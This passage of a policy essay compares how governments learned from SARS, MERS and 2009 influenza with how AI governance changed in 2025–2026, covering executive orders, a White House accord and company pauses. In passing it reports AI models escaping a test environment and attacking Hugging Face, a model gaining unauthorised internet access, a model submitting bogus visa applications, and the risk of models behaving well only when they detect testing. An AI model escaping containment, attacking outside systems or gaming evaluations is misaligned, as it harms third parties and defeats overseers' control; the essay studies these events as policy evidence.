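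Even when a disaster leads to new laws, officials may have learned nothing from it. In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), Birkland sorts official responses into five patterns, only one of which involves a careful investigation that leads to a well-designed change. His example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, after which NASA inspected heat shields much more closely. In the other four, legislators act before anyone has investigated, as Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act after September 11; investigators state the obvious to protect officials; the new policy has little to do with the findings; or nobody acts on good findings. He calls reports that officials write mainly for show "fantasy learning documents". He gives examples but doesn't count cases, so it is unclear how often real learning happens, though he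 considers most of the failures common.

Birkland also warns that people use disasters to promote policies they already wanted, as Vice President Dick Cheney did when he used the September 11 attacks to argue for invading Iraq. After an AI-driven cyberattack, a ministry that had long wanted more surveillance powers could easily claim that the attack showed the need for them.

DeLeo and colleagues add that windows usually open as experience of a problem builds up, and seldom because of a single event. They also think COVID-19 fits the definition poorly, because it spread slowly, affected everyone and did not surprise experts. Unemployment caused by AI would fit poorly for similar reasons, but a blackout that investigators traced to an AI system would fit well.

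### Taiwan after SARS

SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, reached Taiwan in 2003. Estimates of the deaths there range from 73 to 181. According to *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2020), central and local governments had overlapping responsibilities, and the way the authorities locked down a Taipei hospital remained controversial for years.

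The government then rewrote much of its law on communicable diseases. It gave the health ministry the sole power to declare a public health emergency, so that officials would not contradict one another. It also set up a network of designated hospitals, which helped provide 21,000 beds in ordinary isolation rooms and 1,100 in rooms with negative air pressure, which keeps a virus from drifting out. In 2004 the government opened a command centre to share information between central, regional and local authorities (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19*).

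Taiwan reacted early to COVID-19. On December 31, 2019, officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for fever. On January 20 the government activated an epidemic command centre, one day before it confirmed its first case. It barred Wuhan residents on January 23 and banned mask exports the next day. *Maintaining mask stockpiles in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Chiang, Chiang and Chiang, 2020) reports that the government already had 44 million surgical masks. Factories then raised daily output from 2.4 million masks to 13 million by early March.

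Taiwanese officials also closed a loophole that SARS had exposed. In 2003, some infected travellers hid where they had been to escape quarantine. In 2020, doctors could see a patient's recent travel from their health insurance card. One early forecast ranked Taiwan second among the places COVID-19 would affect most, but by the end of November 2020 it had recorded 679 cases and seven deaths, according to *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread*.

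Besides SARS, Lin and colleagues point to Taiwan's distrust of the Chinese government and its exclusion from the World Health Organization, which had taught officials to rely on themselves, as reasons for its success against COVID-19. Being an island may also have helped. New Zealand, another island country, had hardly any experience of SARS but ended 2020 with only 25 COVID-19 deaths among five million people, so a country could do well without an earlier shock. Still, Taiwan's response used laws, offices and hospital rooms that it had created because of SARS, which is better evidence that SARS helped than the low death toll alone.

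The new powers and preparations had flaws. Lin and colleagues find no legal basis for the command centre's decision to publish the names of quarantined people who had travelled unnecessarily. In May 2021 an outbreak at a quarantine hotel spread through the country, and total deaths rose from 12 to about 650 within seven weeks. Wang and colleagues blame loose isolation rules, too little testing and a lack of vaccination.

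### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a traveller brought another coronavirus disease, MERS, to South Korea. It infected 186 people, mostly in hospitals, and killed 38 of them. The government quarantined about 17,000 people and faced harsh criticism for reacting slowly.

Testing was one of the main problems in South Korea's MERS outbreak. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains that the national disease agency did every test itself for the first weeks. When it let private laboratories help, no approved MERS test existed, so they had to use products made for research, and officials first had to work out which ones were accurate.

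After the outbreak, South Korea created an emergency procedure for approving tests, and the agency formed a standing group with private experts. The government raised its budget for infectious diseases from $58 million to $135 million in a single year (Lee 2020, *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*). About half of that went to research and development, including work on test kits. The government also opened an operations centre that monitored for outbreaks around the clock and ran regular simulations (*Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management*).

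The emergency procedure was slow at first. South Korea used it in 2016 for the Zika virus, and it took about 60 days to approve tests and prepare private laboratories. For COVID-19, the same steps took ten days. On January 28, 2020, when the country had four confirmed patients, the agency invited test makers to apply, and it published its own testing method the next day. Regulators approved the first test on February 4. Forty-seven medical institutions had started testing by February 7, and national capacity had risen from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day. Eleven days later, officials found a case linked to a church in the city of Daegu, and they soon had to test about 9,000 of the church's members.

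Park and colleagues work for the agency whose success they describe, but the dates support their account. By the end of 2020, about 900 people had died of COVID-19 in South Korea, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain, which has about 30% more people. Testing cannot explain the whole difference, because South Koreans also wore masks readily and the authorities traced infected people through phone locations, card payments and security cameras.

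The improvement from 60 days to ten came partly because officials had practised the new procedure during the Zika outbreak, before they badly needed it, and because both tests relied on the same laboratory technique. Park and colleagues expect a completely unfamiliar pathogen to take longer. Some planned reforms never happened. *COVID-19 in South Korea* notes that the country had not built specialised hospitals for infectious diseases, and that the disease agency was still part of the health ministry.

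### How Canada's preparations decayed

Canada is a useful comparison with Taiwan because SARS hit both in the same year. In Toronto, it infected 374 people and killed 44. Canada also responded vigorously, founding a national public health agency and stockpiling protective equipment.

Most of Canada's pandemic preparations had weakened by 2020. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (Witek and Schwartz, 2022) describes how a legal change took control of the public health agency's staff and budget away from its chief doctor. Late in 2018, officials told a unit that scanned the world for outbreaks to concentrate on domestic matters. In 2019 they closed a warehouse and disposed of two million expired masks, and a year later Canadian doctors were reusing masks.

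Witek and Schwartz call this "atrophy of vigilance". Under this theory, safety measures start to slacken within a year or two if nothing else goes wrong, and the decline is well advanced within ten years. Taiwan maintained its preparations for the 17 years between SARS and COVID-19, perhaps because it kept using them. Its command centre dealt with influenza in 2009 and 2013 and with dengue fever in 2015.

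An outside watchdog may also slow the decline. Witek and Schwartz cite research on the advisory councils that the US government required after the Exxon Valdez spill. The research suggests that such bodies can keep people vigilant for many years without another disaster.

Lost capacity can therefore recover while lessons fade, so a shock may help most if the next threat arrives after the repairs but before people have forgotten what they learned. The earlier calculation was too generous in assuming that each yearly shock permanently added five points of capacity, since those gains can fade. AI incidents, unlike pandemics, are frequent enough to keep people in practice, but they may become so frequent that people stop paying attention.

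### The 2009 influenza pandemic in Europe

In 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza, or swine flu, spread around the world. Governments had plans, but *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime* notes that the plans assumed a severe pandemic and made little allowance for a mild one.

According to The Irish Times' *France pays a high price for ignoring those who predicted a pandemic* (2020), France had 2.2 billion surgical masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered enough vaccine for 42 million people. Fewer than six million accepted it, and the virus killed only 342 people in France. Critics accused Bachelot of wasting a billion euros. Both houses of parliament and the state auditor held inquiries, and her political career collapsed. She later said politicians had concluded from her experience that "it was riskier to do too much than too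 little".

The stock of masks fell to 1.4 billion in 2011, 714 million in 2017 and 117 million by the spring of 2020. The state made hospitals responsible for protecting medical staff. But the hospitals were under orders to save money and did not want to buy masks they might never use. Budget cuts after the 2008 financial crisis would probably have reduced the stock anyway, but the ridicule of 2009 made the stock harder to defend.

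Knowing about the danger was not enough to reverse this. In 2016 Jérôme Salomon, a doctor, warned the future president Emmanuel Macron that France was not ready for a pandemic. Two years later Salomon became the country's most senior health official. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that a Senate inquiry criticised him for choosing not to renew the surgical masks that autumn.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the mild 2009 flu pandemic had "lulled" the UK's governments into a false sense of security. An official review in 2010 had warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. But the 2011 national strategy concentrated on influenza and on coping with its effects. Planners aimed to manage up to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, and gave too little thought to stopping the disease from spreading.

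British officials also knew what South Korea had done about MERS. In February 2016 they simulated a MERS outbreak in England and agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on the South Korean response and a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it completed neither the paper nor the plan. The exercise took place about two years before preparations for a no-deal Brexit began to take staff away. Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary for most of the period, said that Britain might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from East Asia, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* (2024).

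### Krakovna's comparison with AI

Some AI researchers saw the pandemic as a rehearsal for a gradual AI takeoff. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Victoria Krakovna (2020) asked whether governments had used three supposed advantages of gradual progress against COVID-19: learning from weaker versions of the threat, acting on warning signs, and agreeing in time that the problem is serious.

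Krakovna thought most governments had wasted their chances to prepare for COVID-19. What they had learned from SARS did not apply well, because COVID-19 could spread from people without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed the disease as similar to the flu. Doing nothing seemed more sensible than acting early, which looked like panic. She expected the same with AI, and concluded that without more competent institutions, a gradual takeoff might not be much safer than a sudden one.

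Matthew Barnett, who expects governments to respond well to AI, replied that the pandemic was more like a sudden takeoff. The virus had been irrelevant to almost everyone until it was everywhere, whereas AI in a gradual takeoff would already be doing much of the world's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna agreed that the response in 2020 was a better guide to a takeoff lasting months than to a gradual one. But she thought the lack of preparation beforehand was relevant to a gradual takeoff, since experts had been warning of a pandemic for years. She also doubted that familiarity would make people cautious, because someone with a helpful household robot might take its good behaviour as proof that fears about AI were exaggerated.

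Rohin Shah, who then wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, also objected that most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for a problem that developed over several years. He granted that they might act more slowly without an obvious crisis. His second objection was that COVID-19 had caused many unfamiliar problems, while the causes of misbehaviour in AI systems would stay much the same as the systems improved. Another reader pointed out that governments had failed at familiar problems too, and Shah accepted that this weakened his argument.

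Shah's most important point was that AI developers could prevent an emergency, whereas governments cannot stop new diseases from appearing and have to react to them. Developers could study why weaker models misbehave and then avoid building a powerful model with the same fault. This depends on whether the causes stay the same in more powerful models, which nobody could settle in 2020.

Taiwan and South Korea are evidence against Krakovna's claim that the lessons of earlier epidemics did not carry over. COVID-19 differed from SARS and MERS, but a good testing system and a clear chain of command helped against all three. Her claim is more accurate for countries that had mostly watched the earlier epidemics from a distance, such as Britain, which had one confirmed case of SARS and no deaths. If governments learn mainly from their own disasters, the location of an AI disaster will matter a great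 deal. The most capable models come from the United States and China, and an attack that paralysed a smaller country might alarm the US government no more than South Korea's MERS outbreak alarmed the British government.

When Krakovna later reviewed her essay, she still broadly agreed with it but was a little more hopeful. Governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. She took this as a sign that institutions can improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one, and that disasters involving weaker AI might help them in the same way.

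### The conditions for learning

| Earlier shock | What the government had or built | In early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| SARS in Taiwan, 2003 | Clear legal authority, a command centre, isolation rooms | Activated an epidemic command centre a day before the first case |
| MERS in South Korea, 2015 | Emergency approval of tests, a larger budget | Approved a test 15 days after the first case |
| SARS in Canada, 2003 | A public health agency, stocks of equipment | Short of masks, with a weakened warning unit |
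| Influenza in France, 2009 | 2.2 billion masks | 117 million masks left |
| Influenza in Britain, 2009 | A strategy for influenza | No plan for mass testing or quarantine |

Taiwan and South Korea had several advantages. Everyone could see what had caused the harm and which parts of the response had failed. The outbreaks were frightening but left hospitals and ministries intact. Both governments had years to rebuild and could improve existing laws and agencies. The next threat was another coronavirus. Canada had the same advantages, but they were not enough, because a government also needs some way to maintain what it builds.

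AI's role in a disruption has often been unclear. Economists disagree about how far AI explains the fall in hiring of young office workers, and victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI. But when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, people could identify the systems and the company responsible. Incidents like that are more likely to produce rules aimed at the models themselves.

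The damage so far has been small enough for institutions to survive it, though Costa Rica's experience in 2022 shows how badly a determined attacker can disrupt a government. At present, the greater risk in rich countries may be that ministers become reluctant to prepare, as happened in France. This could happen if a minister spent heavily preparing for an AI attack that never came and was then criticised as Bachelot was.

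Legislators already have many proposals, and governments have adopted some AI rules since 2025, so they would have policies to draw on when a shock made new legislation politically possible. But many of the proposals have little to do with dangerous AI, and legislators may pass unhelpful ones after a shock.

Whether institutions will have enough time is much more doubtful. South Korea had about four and a half years between MERS and COVID-19, enough to change the law, try the new procedure on Zika and improve it. In 2026, AI models took only eight months to progress from the UK AI Security Institute's weakly defended test network to its hardest one. A government might pass a law in that time, but it would hardly have time to try the new procedure, find that it took 60 days and cut that to ten.

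Dangerous AI will resemble weaker AI more closely in some kinds of disruption than in others. Shah's argument gives some reason to expect faults in today's models to reappear in stronger ones. But airport fever checks worked better against SARS than against COVID-19, and a safety test that catches faults in today's models could miss them in a stronger model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of testing. Responding to cyberattacks is probably the most useful practice, because the skills used to expel criminals from a network would also help against an escaped model. Institutions would not gain those skills by running a retraining scheme for displaced accountants.

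## What AI disruption has so far done to AI governance

Governments and AI companies made and abandoned many rules in 2025 and 2026, but few of these changes are clear evidence that disruption has helped or harmed AI governance. A new rule is evidence that disruption helped only if disruption was one of its causes and the rule gave somebody powers, staff, tests or means of enforcement that they had lacked. An abandoned rule is evidence of harm only if disruption was the reason for abandoning it.

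### Laws from before the 2026 shocks

Some of the strictest American rules for advanced models predate the jump in AI hacking. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. It creates an oversight office but does not take effect until January 2027.

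No AI disaster preceded either law. California's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and asked experts for advice, which legislators used in writing SB 53. This fits Barnett's view that politicians plan ahead and listen to experts. But the largest fine would mean little to a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and neither state can do much about a model trained abroad.

Past harm led to narrower laws. After teenage boys used AI to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, almost unanimously. Websites have to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't. California regulated companion chatbots that October, after parents had blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. Operators now need a procedure for users who talk about killing themselves, and people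 harmed by a violation can sue. Victims and their families campaigned for both laws, so the harm was clearly a cause. Both laws can be enforced, but neither would help anyone stop a dangerous training run.

Meanwhile, the federal government was removing rules. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The department later intervened in xAI's lawsuit challenging a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In mid-2026, members of both parties were circulating a draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

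### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a government review of new AI models before their release. A legal analysis on Mondaq identifies the catalyst as models that could find and exploit serious software flaws unaided, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) also connects the order with reports of these abilities. Both are lawyers' interpretations rather than officials' own accounts, but the order's timing and content support them, since Anthropic had shown Mythos Preview to selected partners in April and the order deals mostly with cybersecurity. The order was a drastic change in the administration's position, according to the headline of Cameron (2026), *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

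The order nearly failed when the administration called off a signing ceremony on May 21, after technology executives had already gathered at the White House. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* attributes the cancellation to concern about American competitiveness. Although fear of AI hacking had brought the issue to the president, fear of losing the AI race led the administration to cut the review period from 90 days to 30 in the version Trump signed privately 12 days later.

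The order's most useful addition is testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the National Security Agency leads work on a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. Models that score above a certain level count as "covered", and their developers may choose to give the government 30 days of access before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order also created a clearinghouse for information about AI-related flaws and told agencies to recruit more security specialists. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers this significant "institutional architecture" even though developers' participation is voluntary.

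None of this came with new money, and the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested funding for it in the next budget. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had to extend its services to states and towns soon after losing nearly a third of its staff. The order did not define a covered model, and developers can decline to take part. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order for what it still let companies release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Some of its tasks resemble ones in the Biden order that Trump had revoked 16 months earlier, so part of the gain only replaced what that revocation had removed.

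The administration has been less gentle in practice. By July, it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. This may be the best available evidence of implementation capacity, because officials identified a model they considered dangerous and got a leading company to withdraw it. Other companies might now hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" review. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. But the use of this power depends on what the president wants. A president who thought the danger was a hoax could leave it unused, or use it against companies he disliked.

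*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials finished the testing framework in early August. Rogue AI agents had breached several companies weeks earlier, but the June order had already set a deadline of August 1, so the timing doesn't show that the breaches prompted the framework. The breaches could have changed its contents, but outsiders can't check. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October Conner was still asking which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

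There are decent reasons to keep a hacking test secret, since publishing it would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But legislators cannot judge whether 30 days is long enough if they don't know what the testers do in that time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" when they could have verifiable evidence.

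### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The next round of measures followed misbehaviour by the models themselves. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and other incidents came to light over the summer. On September 29, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord promising "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. This is a journalist's judgement, but it is hard to think of another reason for these six companies to sign a safety pact that week.

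*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it, and it refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", which gives them no added capacity.

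On October 4 Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). All of them already have demanding jobs, so the task force adds coordination, but it is not clear that it adds staff. Its first stated aim is to keep America ahead in AI. The trade commission can sue companies that deceive the public, so its chairman might be able to act against a developer that broke its promises under the accord.

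A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident spurred the task force's first action, a directive. The task force then adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and told AI companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's 120-day period ends in February 2027.

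The bogus visa applications led to a reporting rule within days, even though they seem to have hurt nobody. This is a small piece of evidence that warning shots can work, since reporting helps officials notice danger. California already required some incident reports, but its law concentrates on events that injure people or clearly raise the risk of a catastrophe, so it might not cover a bogus visa application.

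On December 3 the task force and the companies set the first deadlines under their accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes as "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Auditors with good access could find problems that the government would otherwise miss, but an auditor chosen by the company it inspects has a reason to report fewer of them. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors, but the accord does not yet have an equivalent.

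The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei mentions approvingly in a footnote to his November essay. The hotline is presumably modeled on the one set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. Two governments that distrust each other may still want to know quickly whether an attack came from a rival or from a runaway program, though a hotline can't make either of them stop training AI.

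### What companies did themselves

Company measures can make an emergency less likely, but they add to public capacity only if a government can rely on them. OpenAI has taken the most concrete measures. Axios reported in August that the company would pause some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

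The incident clearly caused the second pause. The halt system is a lasting improvement, because a government that ordered OpenAI to stop would no longer have to wait for engineers to work out how. But it works only on computers that OpenAI controls, and someone still has to decide to use it. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The company learned only after the harm had occurred, which is roughly what Birkland would expect of a focusing event.

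On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies also called for government action by signing an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signers were concerned about AI that builds better AI, so the letter was mainly a reaction to the approach of dangerous AI rather than to disruption from weaker AI.

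*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the first being that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other developers supported the call but governments could not agree on what to do. Amodei had complained of this in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

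In November he moved from a general call to an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements:

- developers assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders test and audit them;
- evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees;
- a speed limit keeps AI from taking over the whole process of improving AI;
- government and industry control the overall pace of progress.

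The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training, a power the June order doesn't give it. He rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

So far this is only a proposal, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits OpenAI with also wanting to pace development. Companies seem to agree more easily that everyone should slow down than on who should have the power to enforce a slowdown.

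Anthropic also announced that it would delay training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun working with may matter more, because in an emergency they could tell officials whether to believe the company.

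### Promises and teams that disappeared

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not guarantee adequate safety measures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Nine months later the company delayed training anyway, but it can end a voluntary delay at any time.

OpenAI may also have lost its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers both sides. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to its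 head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn its story.

Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects, and apparently nobody lost a job. The concern is that no single team would see the whole of a danger that could involve several subjects, such as a model that hacks a laboratory to obtain a pathogen. The company reportedly called the change streamlining before it sold shares to the public. If so, disruption did not cause the change, although it is discouraging that the attack did not prevent it.

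The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Technical standards were not ready, and companies had complained about the cost. The proposal did not remove the duties of developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, so it mostly affected protection against social harm.

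Trump's position shifted repeatedly. In early November 2026 he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Two weeks later his task force was setting deadlines for auditors. As a result, the government is willing to press companies to regulate themselves but resists regulating them by law.

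The usual reasons for these reversals were competition, cost and the wish to stay ahead of China. None happened because unemployment exhausted public funds, hackers stopped a ministry from functioning or voters lost trust in the state, so they give little support to the four premises. They fit better with a different mechanism, in which the commercial success of weaker AI makes governments and companies less willing to restrain it. In its draft share prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

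### Data centres as a target

Leicht fears that governments will react strongly to the wrong thing. The local limits on data centres that voters approved in November, none of which requires anyone to test a model, are the most obvious candidate for such a reaction.

Local limits could still help by accident, by slowing AI development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers' computing power grows fourfold each year and that better methods make each unit of it three times as useful. Effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year and takes 2.8 years to grow a thousandfold. If local limits cut the growth in computing power to twofold a year, it would take 3.9 years. The extra year could help an unprepared government more than many of the measures it has passed to govern AI.

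The delay could be much smaller in practice. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and they could switch some of these to training and charge customers more. They could also build abroad, where American inspectors would have less access. Restricting construction in one county may only move it to the next. Even a year's delay would be useful only if somebody used the time.

It is unclear whether anger about data centres makes better AI rules less likely. A county vote uses no time in Congress, and the officials who decide on building permits would not otherwise be testing AI models. The greater danger is that politicians will respond to voters' general worries about AI by offering a ban on data centre construction, then regard the matter as settled. People who first organised against a data centre may also go on to support AI safety rules. Neither has clearly happened yet.

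The federal focus on hacking is also misdirected, but less so. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, to AI security. A model that tests as poor at hacking could still deceive its developers or help someone make a biological weapon. But an escaped model would probably need to hack, so testing for hacking skill is much more relevant to dangerous AI than limiting construction.

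### What governments reacted to

Harm to the public has led to different measures from misbehaviour by the most advanced models.

| What came first | What governments did | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake nude pictures | Take It Down Act | Yes, on websites |
| Teenagers' suicides | California's chatbot law | Yes, on chatbot operators |
| Anger about bills, water and land | Local limits on data centres | Yes, on builders |
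| Models that can exploit software flaws | June order and testing framework | No, for developers |
| Models that attacked outside systems | White House accord | No |

Social harm led to binding rules that do little about dangerous AI, while signs of danger led to relevant measures that companies can mostly ignore. This could be a coincidence, since there are only five cases and the last two are very recent. But a plausible explanation is that victims and neighbours want something specific and can campaign for it, whereas the people who know most about misbehaving models work for a few companies that the government does not want to slow down.

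The last two rows are also weaker evidence about the effects of disruption. A model that breaks out of a test is an early version of the danger itself. It has not put people out of work or shut down a ministry's email, so a government's response to it is little evidence of how the same government would cope after years of such damage. Neither the accord nor its weakness can show whether job losses or fake videos make institutions better or worse at responding. Job losses, the disruption that worries Leicht most, have not yet led to a major American law on advanced AI.

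It is too early to conclude much from the absence of a stronger law. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the Dodd–Frank Act 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. By early December 2026, only about five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, and a new Congress would take office in January.

The record also doesn't show whether governments were responding to disruption or to progress in AI. The models that frightened officials in 2026 also made dangerous AI seem closer, and governments might have acted for that reason alone. No one has measured the government's ability to respond before and after the disruption. A useful measure would include how many people at the National Security Agency can test a model, how often companies have refused a review, and how quickly officials could repeat the order they gave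 Anthropic. None of these figures is public. Some evidence should be available by January, when it should be known whether all six companies have hired the auditors, and perhaps whether the auditors will report to the government as well as to the companies that pay them.

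## Measures that protect the capacity to respond

Governments can prepare for dangerous AI before settling whether disruption from weaker AI does more harm than good. Some measures would help in either case, such as keeping an emergency plan on paper in case the network fails. Others look better on one view than on the other. Support for displaced workers might calm politics, for example, but someone who hopes that disruption will bring reform could worry that this support would reduce the pressure for change.

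### Adapting society to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changing AI from changing the society around it. Governments and companies can influence which systems exist and who can use them, for instance by banning a training run or making a model refuse harmful requests. Adaptation reduces the harm from AI without changing the systems or who can use them. It complements the first approach, as flood defences complement cuts in carbon emissions.

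Adaptation becomes more important as AI gets cheaper. In 2020 the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later another company offered to match the model's performance for a tenth of that. A government that relied only on controlling access would eventually have to watch very small organisations, and perhaps individuals.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a sequence in which a harmful use of AI causes an initial harm, which then has a wider impact. Avoidance measures make the harmful use harder or less attractive, defence measures keep it from causing the initial harm, and remedy measures limit the wider impact.

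Suppose a government agency can halt dangerous AI training, and criminals try to break into its network by sending its staff convincing emails written with AI. To avoid the attack, the agency could stop publishing staff contact details, and the government could agree with other countries to prosecute the attackers. As a defence, the agency could require a colleague's approval before anyone opens its most sensitive files. Remedies would have to work after the attackers had shut down the network, so the agency could keep a printed list of telephone numbers at AI companies, some laptops that never connect to the main network, and a halt order that needs only a name and a signature.

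Society also has to keep adapting as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people assess the risks, compare possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure how well they work. They call the capacity to keep repeating this cycle "resilience". In the example, testers might find that a new model's emails fool a third of the staff. The agency compares extra training with the approval rule and chooses the rule. It then switches off its own network and times how long it takes to issue a mock halt order. If the first drill takes 30 hours and the next takes four, its implementation capacity has improved. When a better model comes out, the agency repeats the tests.

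The printed list and spare laptops would be as useful after a faulty update as after an attack, so they are worth having on either view of disruption. But the cycle of adaptation depends on people surviving their mistakes, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms could become permanent if left unchecked even briefly. Adaptation is therefore better suited to weaker AI, where it can prevent some of the damage that would leave a government less able to deal with dangerous AI. It can also be slow, as when societies took decades to act against smoking after they understood its dangers.

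### Leicht's case for starting with politics

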